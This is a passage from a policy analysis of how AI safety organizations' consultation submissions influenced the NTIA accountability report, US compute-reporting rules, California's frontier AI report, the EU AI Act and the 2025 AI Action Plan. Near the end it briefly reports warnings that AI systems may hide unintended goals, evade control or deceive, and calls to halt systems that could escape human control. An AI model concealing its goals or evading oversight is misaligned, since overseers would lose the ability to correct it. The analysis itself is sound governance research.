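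Objections also came from groups that wanted tougher regulation. In August 2023 the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC wrote that complex frameworks relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the leading companies and burden small ones. They were criticizing audits, but the same concern applies to licensing, because a large company can spread the cost of an application over far more customers than a start-up can. Microsoft's support for licenses did little to remove this concern.

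Imbue found that companies and industry groups generally favored self-regulation, while nonprofits and academics called for enforceable legal standards. Companies that were open to regulation usually wanted it to be narrow. On licensing, though, Microsoft's position was closer to the Center for AI Safety's than to most of the industry's.

### How the report used the submissions

The first 180 footnotes of Goodman's report cover the survey of respondents' views, the chapters on disclosure and access, and the start of the chapter on evaluations. In them, Goodman cites six AI safety organizations a total of 12 times, about as often as she cites one AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. She also relies heavily on the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of scholars and practitioners who wrote about audits, access and incident reporting.

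| Respondent | Notes citing its submission, among the first 180 | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 | Privacy, documentation, division of work among regulators |
| AI Policy and Governance Working Group | 9 | Audits, access for evaluators, incident database |
| Anthropic | 6 | Mandatory testing, training runs, shortage of testers |
| ARC | 5 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for auditors |
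| GovAI | 3 | Secure access for researchers, datasheets |
| OpenAI | 3 | Risk assessments, voluntary commitments |
| Center for AI Safety | 1 | Certification of frontier models |
| SaferAI | 1 | Tests and audits before deployment |
| The Future Society | 1 | Regulation across sectors |
| Campaign for AI Safety | 1 | Public disclosure by developers |

Of the 12 citations of AI safety organizations, six support statements that Goodman makes for the NTIA. For example, Goodman cites ARC and SaferAI to support the statement that some models "should not be deployed until they have been independently evaluated". The other six only report an organization's opinion, usually alongside those of other respondents. None of the 12 introduces a proposal in order to reject it.

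Love found a different pattern in binding rules, where agencies often cited submissions they rejected. The NTIA could leave out proposals it disliked, so the absence of rejections doesn't mean it agreed with everything these organizations sent.

Some of the supporting citations also match their claims less closely than they appear to. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted mandatory publication, but Goodman cites it in support of a weaker measure, that some kinds of documentation should become standard industry practice. She also cites the same sentence from ARC, about the limits of testing a model under its intended deployment, in two notes. One supports deeper testing before release, and the other supports the view that responsibility should follow a system through its whole life because risks change after deployment. The second point is reasonable, but ARC goes on to make a different one in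 its next sentence. A drafter who needs a source for a claim may cite a submission that makes a slightly different one.

ARC also got the most prominent treatment of the six. Goodman quotes its argument about stolen parameters in the main text and describes its comparison with bank supervision, though she attributes both to "one commenter" and names ARC only in the notes. She explains that a researcher looking for unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs, while someone assessing how criminals could misuse an advanced model may need much more. This is close to ARC's argument, and is probably the clearest case of a safety organization supplying technical reasoning that the NTIA found useful.

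### What the NTIA recommended

None of Goodman's eight recommendations proposes a general license for frontier models. The closest is that federal agencies should require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of "high-risk AI model classes and systems" as needed. It adds that evaluation or certification should be mandatory in some circumstances for systems that pose a high risk to rights or safety, and for some of them before release. Elsewhere the report mentions "pre-release certification (or licensing) in some cases".

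This gives the Center for AI Safety part of what it wanted, because Goodman accepted that duties could increase with a model's capabilities as well as its risks. But the recommendation is for agencies to judge risk by "deployment and use contexts", and the NTIA concedes that high risk is difficult to define outside a particular use. A frontier model has no particular use when its developer finishes training it. The framework needs a way to single out such models at that stage, which the NTIA did not provide.

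Independent evaluation fared better in the NTIA's report. Besides its recommendation on mandatory evaluations, the NTIA called for funding and computing power for people who test AI systems, suitable access for evaluators and researchers, and guidelines on audits. Axios led its story with the demand for independent audits and quoted NTIA administrator Alan Davidson as saying that high risk would look different across sectors. The law firm Wiley, in a blog summary titled *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, told companies to note that the NTIA wanted regulatory approaches and not only voluntary ones.

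The NTIA suggested that the government could maintain registries of AI incidents, high-risk deployments and audits. Goodman argued that an incident database should include events that did no actual harm, because safety means more than the absence of accidents. She also thought that companies might need incentives or a legal duty to report enough incidents. AI safety organizations have often asked for incident disclosure, so a researcher measuring preference attainment would count this as a success for them. However, in this passage Goodman cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which was already building an incident database, and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, but no AI safety organization.

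The sources for compute reporting are also indirect. Goodman wrote that developers might give the government confidential information about large training runs, a measure Anthropic had requested. Her note there cites Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and leading developers' July 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. Executive Order 14110 had made such reporting compulsory by the time the report came out.

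### Would the report have differed without them?

One way to approach this question is to check which statements would still have a source without the AI safety organizations. These organizations appear in 11 of the first 180 notes, with ARC and SaferAI sharing one. In nine of the 11, another source backs the same statement. The note on highly capable models, for instance, cites the Center for AI Safety and six other respondents, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The sentence about evaluation before deployment cites draft guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as well as ARC and SaferAI.

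The two remaining notes each cite only one source. One cites ARC for the comparison with bank supervision, but Goodman's summary of her eight recommendations does not propose embedding teams in AI companies. The other cites GovAI for the statement that an interface between researchers and developers can reduce security risks. The recommendations do include tools for access and the National AI Research Resource, so the case that GovAI added something is stronger, though still modest. Goodman introduces most of these citations with "see, e.g.", which marks them as examples rather than a full list of those who made the point. Software companies also used such interfaces long before 2023.

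This test could underestimate the organizations' influence. A drafter may first learn of an idea from one submission and then find five others that agree. Six respondents asking for the same thing may also have persuaded the NTIA when any one of them alone would not have. In that case, removing one submission would change nothing, although removing all six would. The notes don't record the order in which anyone read the submissions, so neither possibility can be confirmed or ruled out.

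The timing suggests other explanations. The submissions arrived by June 2023, and the White House obtained the first voluntary commitments from AI companies in July. Biden signed the executive order in October, and the NTIA published its report the following March. Goodman says that some of the recommendations elaborate on themes in the order, which also bound the NTIA as part of the executive branch. The submissions may have affected the order, since the NTIA said in June 2023 that they would help inform the administration's wider work on AI. But the report's footnotes can't show whether anyone who wrote the order had read the submissions.

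Goodman, the report's principal author, had already published on both audits and disclosure, so she would probably have written about them whatever the submissions said. The report cites a 2023 article in which she and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audits to misrepresent an AI system. It also cites a 2022 study she co-wrote of a British standard for disclosing the algorithms that public bodies use. ARC's detailed arguments about dangerous capabilities seem further from that earlier work, so she is more likely to have learned something new from them.

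An organization did not have to file a submission for the NTIA to cite its work. Microsoft's policy paper on governing AI appears in five of the first 180 notes, while its submission appears in one. Goodman also cites the August 2023 paper by Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which came out two months after the submission deadline. The NTIA also met interested parties and followed public discussions. A well-known report on an organization's website might have served the same purpose as a submission, though a small group like SaferAI had less reason to expect officials to find its website.

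A report can cite a group's submission without adopting its position, as happened to critics of regulation. Goodman cites the R Street Institute for the view that voluntary commitments are enough, then says legal requirements may also be necessary. She cites the Center for Data Innovation for its view that operators matter most, and agrees that they matter, but also holds developers responsible. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) gives the reaction of Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center, who said policymakers should rely on voluntary frameworks and not divert businesses' resources to "hiring more auditors and lawyers". The NTIA had plainly read the Center's submission but still recommended much of what the Center opposed.

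Broad agreement between submissions and recommendations is also weak evidence of influence. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) describes positions that many respondents shared and notes that most of them are congruent with its recommendations. Persuasion would produce that result, but so would an agency giving more space to respondents it already agreed with. The copyright complaints show that a widely shared view could also get very little space. Imbue found that 20 companies used the exact phrase "risk-based" to describe regulation, and all except Imbue supported the idea. When the NTIA recommended matching duties to risk, it agreed with AI safety organizations, but also with most of the companies those organizations wanted it to regulate.

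The footnotes indicate that NTIA staff read these organizations' submissions and that Goodman found several of them useful, especially the technical arguments from ARC and GovAI. Without those two submissions, the discussion of access for evaluators would probably have been less detailed, but the eight recommendations would probably have been much the same.

### What became of the recommendations

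The NTIA could only make recommendations, so other parts of government had to act on them. Goodman's report cited draft OMB guidance that became final the day after the report appeared. The guidance required federal agencies to manage the risks of AI systems that affect rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 but kept some minimum practices for systems it calls high-impact. These rules cover the government's own use of AI, not the release of frontier models.

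The executive order ended less than ten months after the report, and the duty to report training runs ended with it. The US AI Safety Institute, which Goodman had welcomed as an important step, continued under a new name, CAISI. Congress did not create a federal license for frontier models. California's 2025 duty to report critical safety incidents came from the state legislature, and it is hard to connect with the NTIA report, which made a national registry only one of several options. The NTIA had already moved on to another docket, about open model weights.

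### The British and Australian responses

In 2023, the UK government consulted on a white paper that proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply, with no new law at first. In its February 2024 response, the government kept that approach and gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise. It also said that binding requirements on the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems would eventually be necessary, once governments understood the risks better.

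AI safety organizations could welcome that last statement, but it is hard to credit their submissions for it. The response mostly summarized answers by question and by rough proportions of respondents, so readers can trace much less of it to particular submissions than they can with Goodman's notes. Between the white paper and the response, the government had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded its own AI Safety Institute, so ministers had plenty of reasons besides the submissions to take frontier models seriously.

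The money and the institute were easier to deliver than the binding requirements. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models but has not yet introduced a bill. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Australia went further toward binding rules before it backed away from them. Its 2023 discussion paper drew the submissions that Aaronson and Moreno later studied. In its January 2024 interim response, the government promised to consider mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and to work with industry on a voluntary safety standard. In September 2024, it published the voluntary standard and proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing and record-keeping.

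The government kept the voluntary standard but dropped the mandatory guardrails. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing separate AI rules. It also funded an Australian AI Safety Institute. An organization that had asked for mandatory testing could have counted the interim response as a success in January 2024, but would have had to withdraw that claim less than two years later.

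## Drafts compared with final texts

The NTIA's inquiry began with questions, so nobody can compare its report with an earlier draft. When a government consults on a published draft, it puts its intentions on record before anyone responds. A researcher can then see what changed in the final text, find who asked for each change in a submission, and check who else wanted it.

A change in the final text that matches a submission's request may have other causes. Officials also hold meetings and take calls while a consultation is open, and an organization that requests a change in writing may also be requesting it in private. Changes can also follow from new models that companies release in the same weeks, or from drafters reconsidering their own text.

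### The US rule on compute reporting

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make developers report on their largest training runs. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, handled the task. It called the information vital for ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and hard for adversaries to misuse. BIS sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, and gave the public 30 days to comment.

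Under the proposal, a company would have to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The same duty would apply to anyone acquiring a computing cluster above the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, if its connections were faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would have to cover the security of the training process, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

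BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and possibly none. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. It welcomed comments on everything, but especially on the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive data and the thresholds. The executive order had already settled much of the rest.

BIS had also made its own changes before the docket opened. The order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The BIS proposal raised that threshold to 300, which would exclude some clusters, and dropped the single-location condition, which would include others. Anyone who compared a final rule with the order instead of the proposal could have credited respondents with changes that BIS made before hearing from them.

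Four AI safety organizations published their submissions or summaries of them. The Future of Life Institute asked for the most additions, in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024). IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* focused on involving people outside the companies in the process. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted BIS to hear directly from employees. The Center for AI Policy was the most satisfied with the draft and mainly asked for clarifications in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

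| Subject | BIS's proposal | What AI safety organizations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Quarterly notices | Chaudhry: notice of unforeseen behavior within a week. Palisade Research: notice of major, dangerous capability gains within five days. IAPS: extra reports between quarters. Center for AI Policy: keep the quarterly schedule |
| Who reports | Developers and owners of clusters | Chaudhry: a confidential channel for workers. Palisade Research: a protected or anonymous channel, plus quarterly staff interviews. IAPS: a voluntary route for staff and third parties |
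| Test results | Red-team results and the safety measures taken | Chaudhry: raw data, anomalous results and anonymized profiles of the testers. Palisade Research: a summary that non-experts can follow, plus forecasts of future capabilities |
| Hardware | Clusters above the threshold | Chaudhry: a registry of large collections of advanced chips |
| Threshold for models | 10^26 operations | Center for AI Policy: keep computing power as an interim measure |

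Chaudhry supported a workers' channel, arguing that researchers inside a company are likely to see a dangerous capability first but may fear reprisals if they raise it. Palisade Research added that employees could tell BIS when their company's reports were inaccurate or misleading. Both also argued that capabilities can jump within days, so a company that reported only in April and July might leave the government uninformed for weeks.

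These requests overlap, but their details differ enough to trace. A five-day deadline in the final rule would have suggested the influence of Palisade Research, and a seven-day deadline that of the Future of Life Institute. A general clause about urgent reports could have come from any of the organizations, or from a BIS official who had noticed the same gap.

The main disagreement was over thresholds. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, urged BIS to base reporting on a model's performance rather than the computing power used to train it. ITIF pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute, in the same department as BIS, had just drafted guidelines that judged risk by capability. Chaudhry accepted part of ITIF's premise, writing that models were becoming more capable while needing less computing power, but he wanted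 closer tracking of the chips themselves, eventually with built-in security features that would verify their location and use.

BIS appears never to have decided between these positions. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, three months after the docket closed. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry, so the revocation removed BIS's instructions but did not clearly remove its authority. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported in September that the department's spring agenda still listed the rule at the final rule stage.

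That listing shows that BIS had not formally withdrawn the rule by then, but it is weak evidence that the agency meant to issue it. A 2026 summary of a later agenda, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not mention the rule among those pending, completed or withdrawn, but it covered only rules affecting international trade, and this one is about domestic reporting. Most likely, the proposal is dormant and no developer has a duty to report under it.

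All four organizations therefore score zero on preference attainment for their proposed additions. This is almost no evidence of whether BIS found the proposals persuasive, because without a final rule it had no occasion to respond to them. Developers avoided the reporting requirement without having to persuade BIS. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly, which would have made it much harder for a new president to cancel, but BIS could not grant that.

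### The California report on frontier AI

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of AI models costing more than $100 million to train. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to advise on how the state should govern AI. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 with a feedback form. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June and included a chapter on the feedback and the changes to the draft.

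That chapter is more open than most governments are about what critics wanted and what the drafters revised, but it is much less useful for finding out who persuaded them. The group received over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Civil society therefore sent at least 15, presumably including some from AI safety organizations. But the writers promised respondents privacy and attribute no comment to anyone. Some respondents published their submissions, but a published submission that matches a summarized criticism may be one of several that made the same point.

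Bommasani and colleagues attribute the revisions as a whole to their own further review, the feedback, and rapid change in the field. They do not say which of these led to which change.

#### Evaluations

Independent evaluation was already in the draft, so no respondent can be credited with adding it. Respondents who discussed it mostly described obstacles. They said third-party evaluation was an immature field without agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models they were meant to test. The complaint about access resembles what ARC told the NTIA two years earlier, but by 2025 many academics were making it too.

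The final report kept evaluation among its main principles and clarified who would be covered by safe harbors, which are promises that a person acting in good faith will not face legal action or lose access. Some readers could have taken the draft's discussion of safe harbors to mean immunity for AI companies, and the final version made clear that it meant outside researchers. The clarification is useful to anyone who tests models, but it is not much of a policy change.

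The revised chapter on transparency also mentions safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and whistleblower protections for people who are not employees. The second addition closely resembles the federal requests of the previous autumn, when IAPS asked BIS to accept reports from third parties. But respondents in California, whom the report does not name, had also called for a fuller treatment of whistleblowing in general. The resemblance shows that the idea was circulating among people who work on AI policy, but showing that a submission influenced the text would require a dated one with similar wording.

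#### Incident reporting

Bommasani and colleagues use "adverse event reporting", a term common in medicine, for what AI safety organizations usually call incident disclosure. They argue that such a system needs rules on which events count, what reports must contain, who must file them and who can read them. Respondents complained that the draft did not define its central terms, including "incident" and "harm". Others worried about the cost to companies and the difficulty of running a statewide database, and some suggested working with existing reporting efforts.

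In response, the writers put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that a flood of minor reports would not hide the serious ones. They also warned of reporting fatigue and mentioned the immunity that aviation authorities offer to encourage reporting. They did not add the precise definitions that respondents had found missing, and they left the choice of harms to policymakers.

This is difficult to call a victory for AI safety organizations. A narrow definition lowers companies' costs and could leave out the near misses that Goodman had wanted an incident database to include. It could also help safety organizations if the short list consisted of catastrophic risks. The final report recommends mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, and suggests that officials could widen the criteria later. It also mentions a possible exemption for developers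 who test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary. A company could reasonably prefer that exemption to a reporting duty without exceptions.

#### Thresholds

Respondents agreed that compute thresholds had significant flaws. Some argued that the thresholds were still useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly. The writers strengthened their criticism of rules that rely on training compute alone, which moved the report closer to the second group's position.

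The objections to fixed compute thresholds are mostly technical. Different kinds of model need very different amounts of computing power, and better algorithms make any fixed number obsolete. Developers also increasingly use computing power when a model is answering questions, which a count of training operations misses. An advantage of thresholds is that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as a simple first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

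That conclusion matches a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI and a 2023 paper by Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers. The report cites the two papers side by side. GovAI's published research may have helped shape the conclusion, but Bommasani had been working on the question since before the consultation existed.

#### Other explanations for the changes

The writers' earlier work explains a lot of the report's content. Some had written a recommendation by the federal National AI Advisory Committee in favor of adverse event reporting, and several had written papers on safe harbors for researchers who test AI models. Both measures would probably have been in the final report even if no one had filled in the form.

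The draft also went to expert reviewers, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned publicly about catastrophic risk; and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former OpenAI board member. So a researcher from at least one AI safety organization commented on the draft by invitation. If GovAI also sent a submission, we could not tell from the final text whether the submission or the review had influenced the writers. But the reviewers also included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for skepticism about claims of AI catastrophe, and Ion Stoica of Berkeley, who has founded several technology companies.

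Events after the draft's release explain other revisions. Respondents had said that the draft was out of date on evidence of risk from frontier models, and the final introduction has several new paragraphs on the subject. But the report also cites Anthropic's document on the safety testing of Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, two months after the draft. Writers following the field would have wanted to include it even without the submissions.

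Respondents did not get all the changes they wanted. Several objected to comparisons between AI companies and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, arguing that AI companies had voluntarily done much more. The writers revised their case studies but kept lessons from both consumer products and energy. They say they disagree with many of the criticisms they summarize, so the chapter does not list only successes.

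The California feedback seems to have improved definitions, caveats and emphasis while leaving the main recommendations in place. This fits the pattern *When Will They Listen?* found in US rules. The report did not endorse any bill, and the legislature decided separately what to put into SB 53.

### General-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act

The largest change between a draft and a final text on AI came in the European Union. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants would be high-risk, for example, while most video games would not. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, even though OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before.

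The Future of Life Institute criticized that omission in its August 2021 feedback. It argued that a law built around a single intended purpose would fit badly with systems that have many uses, and asked lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems. The Commission received about 300 submissions on the proposal. It normally passes such feedback to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rather than rewriting the proposal itself. Parliament and the Council then negotiate the changes.

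The final Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. All providers must document how they built their models, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US order.

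Compared with the 2024 law, the 2021 feedback looks like an unusually complete success. The Future of Life Institute has encouraged that reading. In his 2024 submission to BIS, Chaudhry wrote that the institute had played "a central role in deliberations" on how the Act treats risks from AI. The institute was presenting its credentials to an American agency and had every reason to describe its role generously, though the claim isn't implausible.

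In November 2021, three months after the feedback closed, the Slovenian government, which then chaired the Council, added a provision on general-purpose AI. Under this provision, putting such a system on the market would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Responsibility would fall on whoever gave it a regulated purpose. Lawmakers had taken up the subject that the Future of Life Institute raised, but their first approach was roughly the opposite of what it wanted.

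France, which chaired the Council next, proposed putting some duties on the original developers. In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed to apply adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses, with the details to follow. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, including specific duties for foundation models. By then, politicians hardly needed a two-year-old submission to see that general-purpose AI mattered.

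In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and more than 50 researchers and advocates also published a statement against excluding general-purpose AI from the Act. Many of the signatories cared more about discrimination, labor and corporate power than about extinction. Large developers generally wanted the duties to fall on the companies that used their models for a particular purpose. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct. The final deal in December still included binding duties, with special attention to the most capable models.

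The compute threshold is similarly weak evidence of influence. It was in neither the Commission's proposal nor the positions that the Council and Parliament took into the final negotiations. It emerged in late 2023, around the time the US government published its own threshold, and the Future of Life Institute's 2021 feedback can't explain the number.

The 2021 proposal already required serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported within 15 days. A researcher who looked only at the final Act and at what AI safety organizations generally want would wrongly count this duty as a gain. The extension of incident reporting to general-purpose models with systemic risk was new, but it was added with the rest of the chapter on those models.

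The Future of Life Institute probably deserves credit for raising the issue when few politicians were thinking about it, and a submission was one way to set the agenda. But the organization kept working on the Act for the next two years, and the public record is not enough to separate the effect of its first submission from that of its later work. The release of ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for how far the final rules went, although it doesn't explain why the Council was already discussing general-purpose AI a year earlier.

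### External evaluation in the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office chaired the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment. The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final Code in July 2025. Readers can therefore trace how a provision changed over several rounds.

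External evaluation is a good provision to follow because the Act does not settle who must carry out the evaluations it requires. Its recitals, which explain the law but do not create duties, mention "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A company could read this as leaving the choice to the developer. An AI safety organization could answer that a developer with a launch date should not be the only judge of whether its model is dangerous.

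The first draft provided for independent expert assessment but left most of the details open. By the third draft, developers would have to obtain independent external risk assessments before putting a model on the market. The two main exceptions were for models that were sufficiently safe, for instance because they were similar to one that had already passed, and for developers that had looked for qualified assessors and failed to find any.

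The final Code kept the requirement and similar exceptions, but narrowed the requirement from external assessments of systemic risk as a whole, as in the third draft, to external model evaluations. A model evaluator may measure whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, while someone assessing the whole risk would also examine the company's safeguards and its reasoning about whether to release the model. The Code also requires a developer that can't find an evaluator to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

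AI safety organizations such as The Future Society and SaferAI had argued for compulsory outside scrutiny, and the final text kept the core of it. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, had objected that the external assessments in the drafts went beyond the Act. Google and Meta criticized the drafts publicly, and Meta refused to sign the final version. The final text was a compromise, closer to the safety organizations' position on the principle of outside scrutiny and closer to industry's on its scope.

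The safety organizations weren't the only ones who wanted external evaluators. Academic researchers had asked for access to models for years, and firms that sell AI testing stood to gain customers. The chairs were also experts with their own views, and several had worked on AI safety. Their backgrounds matter more for understanding the influence of appointments than the influence of submissions, since an expert who already believes in external evaluation may write it into the first draft and then find plenty of comments that support it.

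Industry had ways to influence the Code besides submitting comments. The Commission held separate workshops for the companies that make general-purpose models, reasoning that the Code was written for them. The US government pressed the Commission to drop the Code in the spring of 2025. Either the workshops or the US pressure could explain the narrower wording, although the drafters may also have concluded that too few people were qualified to assess a company's entire approach to risk. California's respondents had similarly complained that spring about a shortage of capable evaluators.

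For an AI safety organization, commenting on the Code was probably more valuable than answering a typical request for information, because the organization could see how the drafters had responded to one round of comments and adjust its arguments for the next. These organizations most likely helped defend the external evaluation provision against others who were trying to remove it. A simple comparison of drafts would miss that kind of influence, because a successful defense leaves the text largely unchanged.

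### Guidance on serious incidents

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. It accepted submissions until November 7. The guidance explains the Act's terms, gives examples and comes with a reporting template. The Code of Practice separately covers incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models.

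Respondents could influence less here than in the earlier consultations, because the Act had already fixed the main points. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, directly or indirectly, so a near miss falls outside the definition and guidance cannot add it.

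The Commission could still decide how to read the word "indirectly". A wider reading means providers have to report more cases such as a doctor relying on a hospital AI system's misreading of a scan. AI safety organizations would generally want a wide reading and companies would want clear limits, so comparing the draft's examples with the final ones is the right test of who had an effect. The Commission also wanted its approach to fit the OECD's work on AI incidents, which could explain a change in terminology no respondent suggested.

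The Code shows how much more room for change there was at the earlier stage. Its deadlines for general-purpose models largely follow the Act's timetable for high-risk systems, but it adds a separate five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. ARC had warned the NTIA about stolen models in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute had pressed BIS to collect more information about companies' security. Developers also fear theft, for commercial reasons, so even this specific addition has more than one plausible source.

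## The 2025 AI Action Plan compared with what was requested

The White House published no draft of its AI Action Plan, so its provisions can't be traced from one version to the next, as they can with the EU's Code of Practice. The public record consists of the February 2025 request for information, the submissions in response, and the plan released on July 23. Some AI safety organizations announced that week that the administration had adopted their proposals. Their submissions support part of that claim, but most of the matching items had other supporters or were already under way.

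### The docket

Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI. In its request for comments, the National Science Foundation said the plan was meant to sustain American dominance in AI and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. It also listed about twenty topics that respondents might address, including explainability, cybersecurity, safety standards and export controls. All four later appeared in the plan in some form, but no respondent can claim to have put them on the agenda, because the request had already listed them.

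Lynne Parker, OSTP's principal deputy director, said in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) that she looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas", a stronger commitment than only considering them.

NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, ran the docket. Its *Comments Received* page holds 10,068 submissions, after officials removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, used AI software to extract the recommendations. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of the submissions, or about 93 percent. More than 90 percent of those were very short, negative and without substance, and about 95 percent concerned copyright.

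IFP found 721 submissions from organizations, containing 4,784 recommendations. It classed 605 of them, almost 13 percent, as about evidence of AI risks. These included calls for testing, incident reporting and interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. IFP classed 1,129 recommendations under infrastructure and 194 under export controls, though one recommendation could count under several topics. Frontier developers tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks, while think tanks concentrated on security and export controls.

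IFP also advocates on AI policy, and its own submission asked for large research projects on AI reliability and security, government capacity to evaluate models, and better enforcement of export controls. Its analysis describes in detail only the popular topics that overlap with its own interests. That is a reason to be careful with its choice of themes, but little reason to doubt the counts.

The plan makes no recommendation on copyright, the subject of nearly nine out of ten submissions. As with the NTIA's report, officials did not rank issues by how many people raised them.

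### What six organizations asked for

IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) mostly proposed tasks for named agencies. For example, it told OSTP which research to fund and asked the standards agency NIST to write guidance on third-party testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made 26 recommendations, many on subjects far from catastrophic risk, such as battery chemistry and scams against the elderly. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) was much narrower. It warned that AI systems may develop unintended goals and conceal them, and asked for standards on how and when developers should measure dangerous capabilities.

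The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) gave top priority to third-party national security audits of advanced models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* emphasized control over the supply of advanced chips. Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) went furthest, calling for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and a mandatory off-switch for all advanced AI.

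The table compares their main requests with the recommendations in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policy documents.

| Subject | Request | Who asked | July 2025 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Government testing of frontier models for national security risks | IAPS, Americans for Responsible Innovation | CAISI to lead, in partnership with developers | Adopted |
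| Evaluations | Standards for measuring autonomy, automated AI research and attempts to evade control or deceive | METR, IAPS | General support for the science of evaluation, with these capabilities unnamed | Weaker form |
| Evaluations | Third-party national security audits | Center for AI Policy | None | Absent |
| Interpretability | More federal research on explaining AI systems | Center for AI Policy, IAPS | A program led by the defense research agency DARPA | Adopted |
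| Incident response | A dedicated system for tracking AI vulnerabilities | IAPS | A new center for sharing threat information, plus existing channels | Weaker form |
| Incident response | A confidential channel for voluntary reports from developers | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Encouragement to share information on vulnerabilities | Weaker form |
| Incident response | Mandatory reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Future of Life Institute | None | Absent |
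| Compute and chips | A feasibility study of checking where chips are | IAPS | Agencies to "explore" location verification | Adopted |
| Compute and chips | Mandatory location checks | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute | Agencies to "explore" location verification | Weaker form |
| Compute and chips | Stronger reporting duties for frontier developers | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Praise for revoking the order that had imposed such duties | Contradicted |
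| Licensing | Continuously renewed licenses for chips that run the riskiest models | Future of Life Institute | None | Absent |
| Licensing | A moratorium on systems that could escape human control | Future of Life Institute | Faster development | Contradicted |
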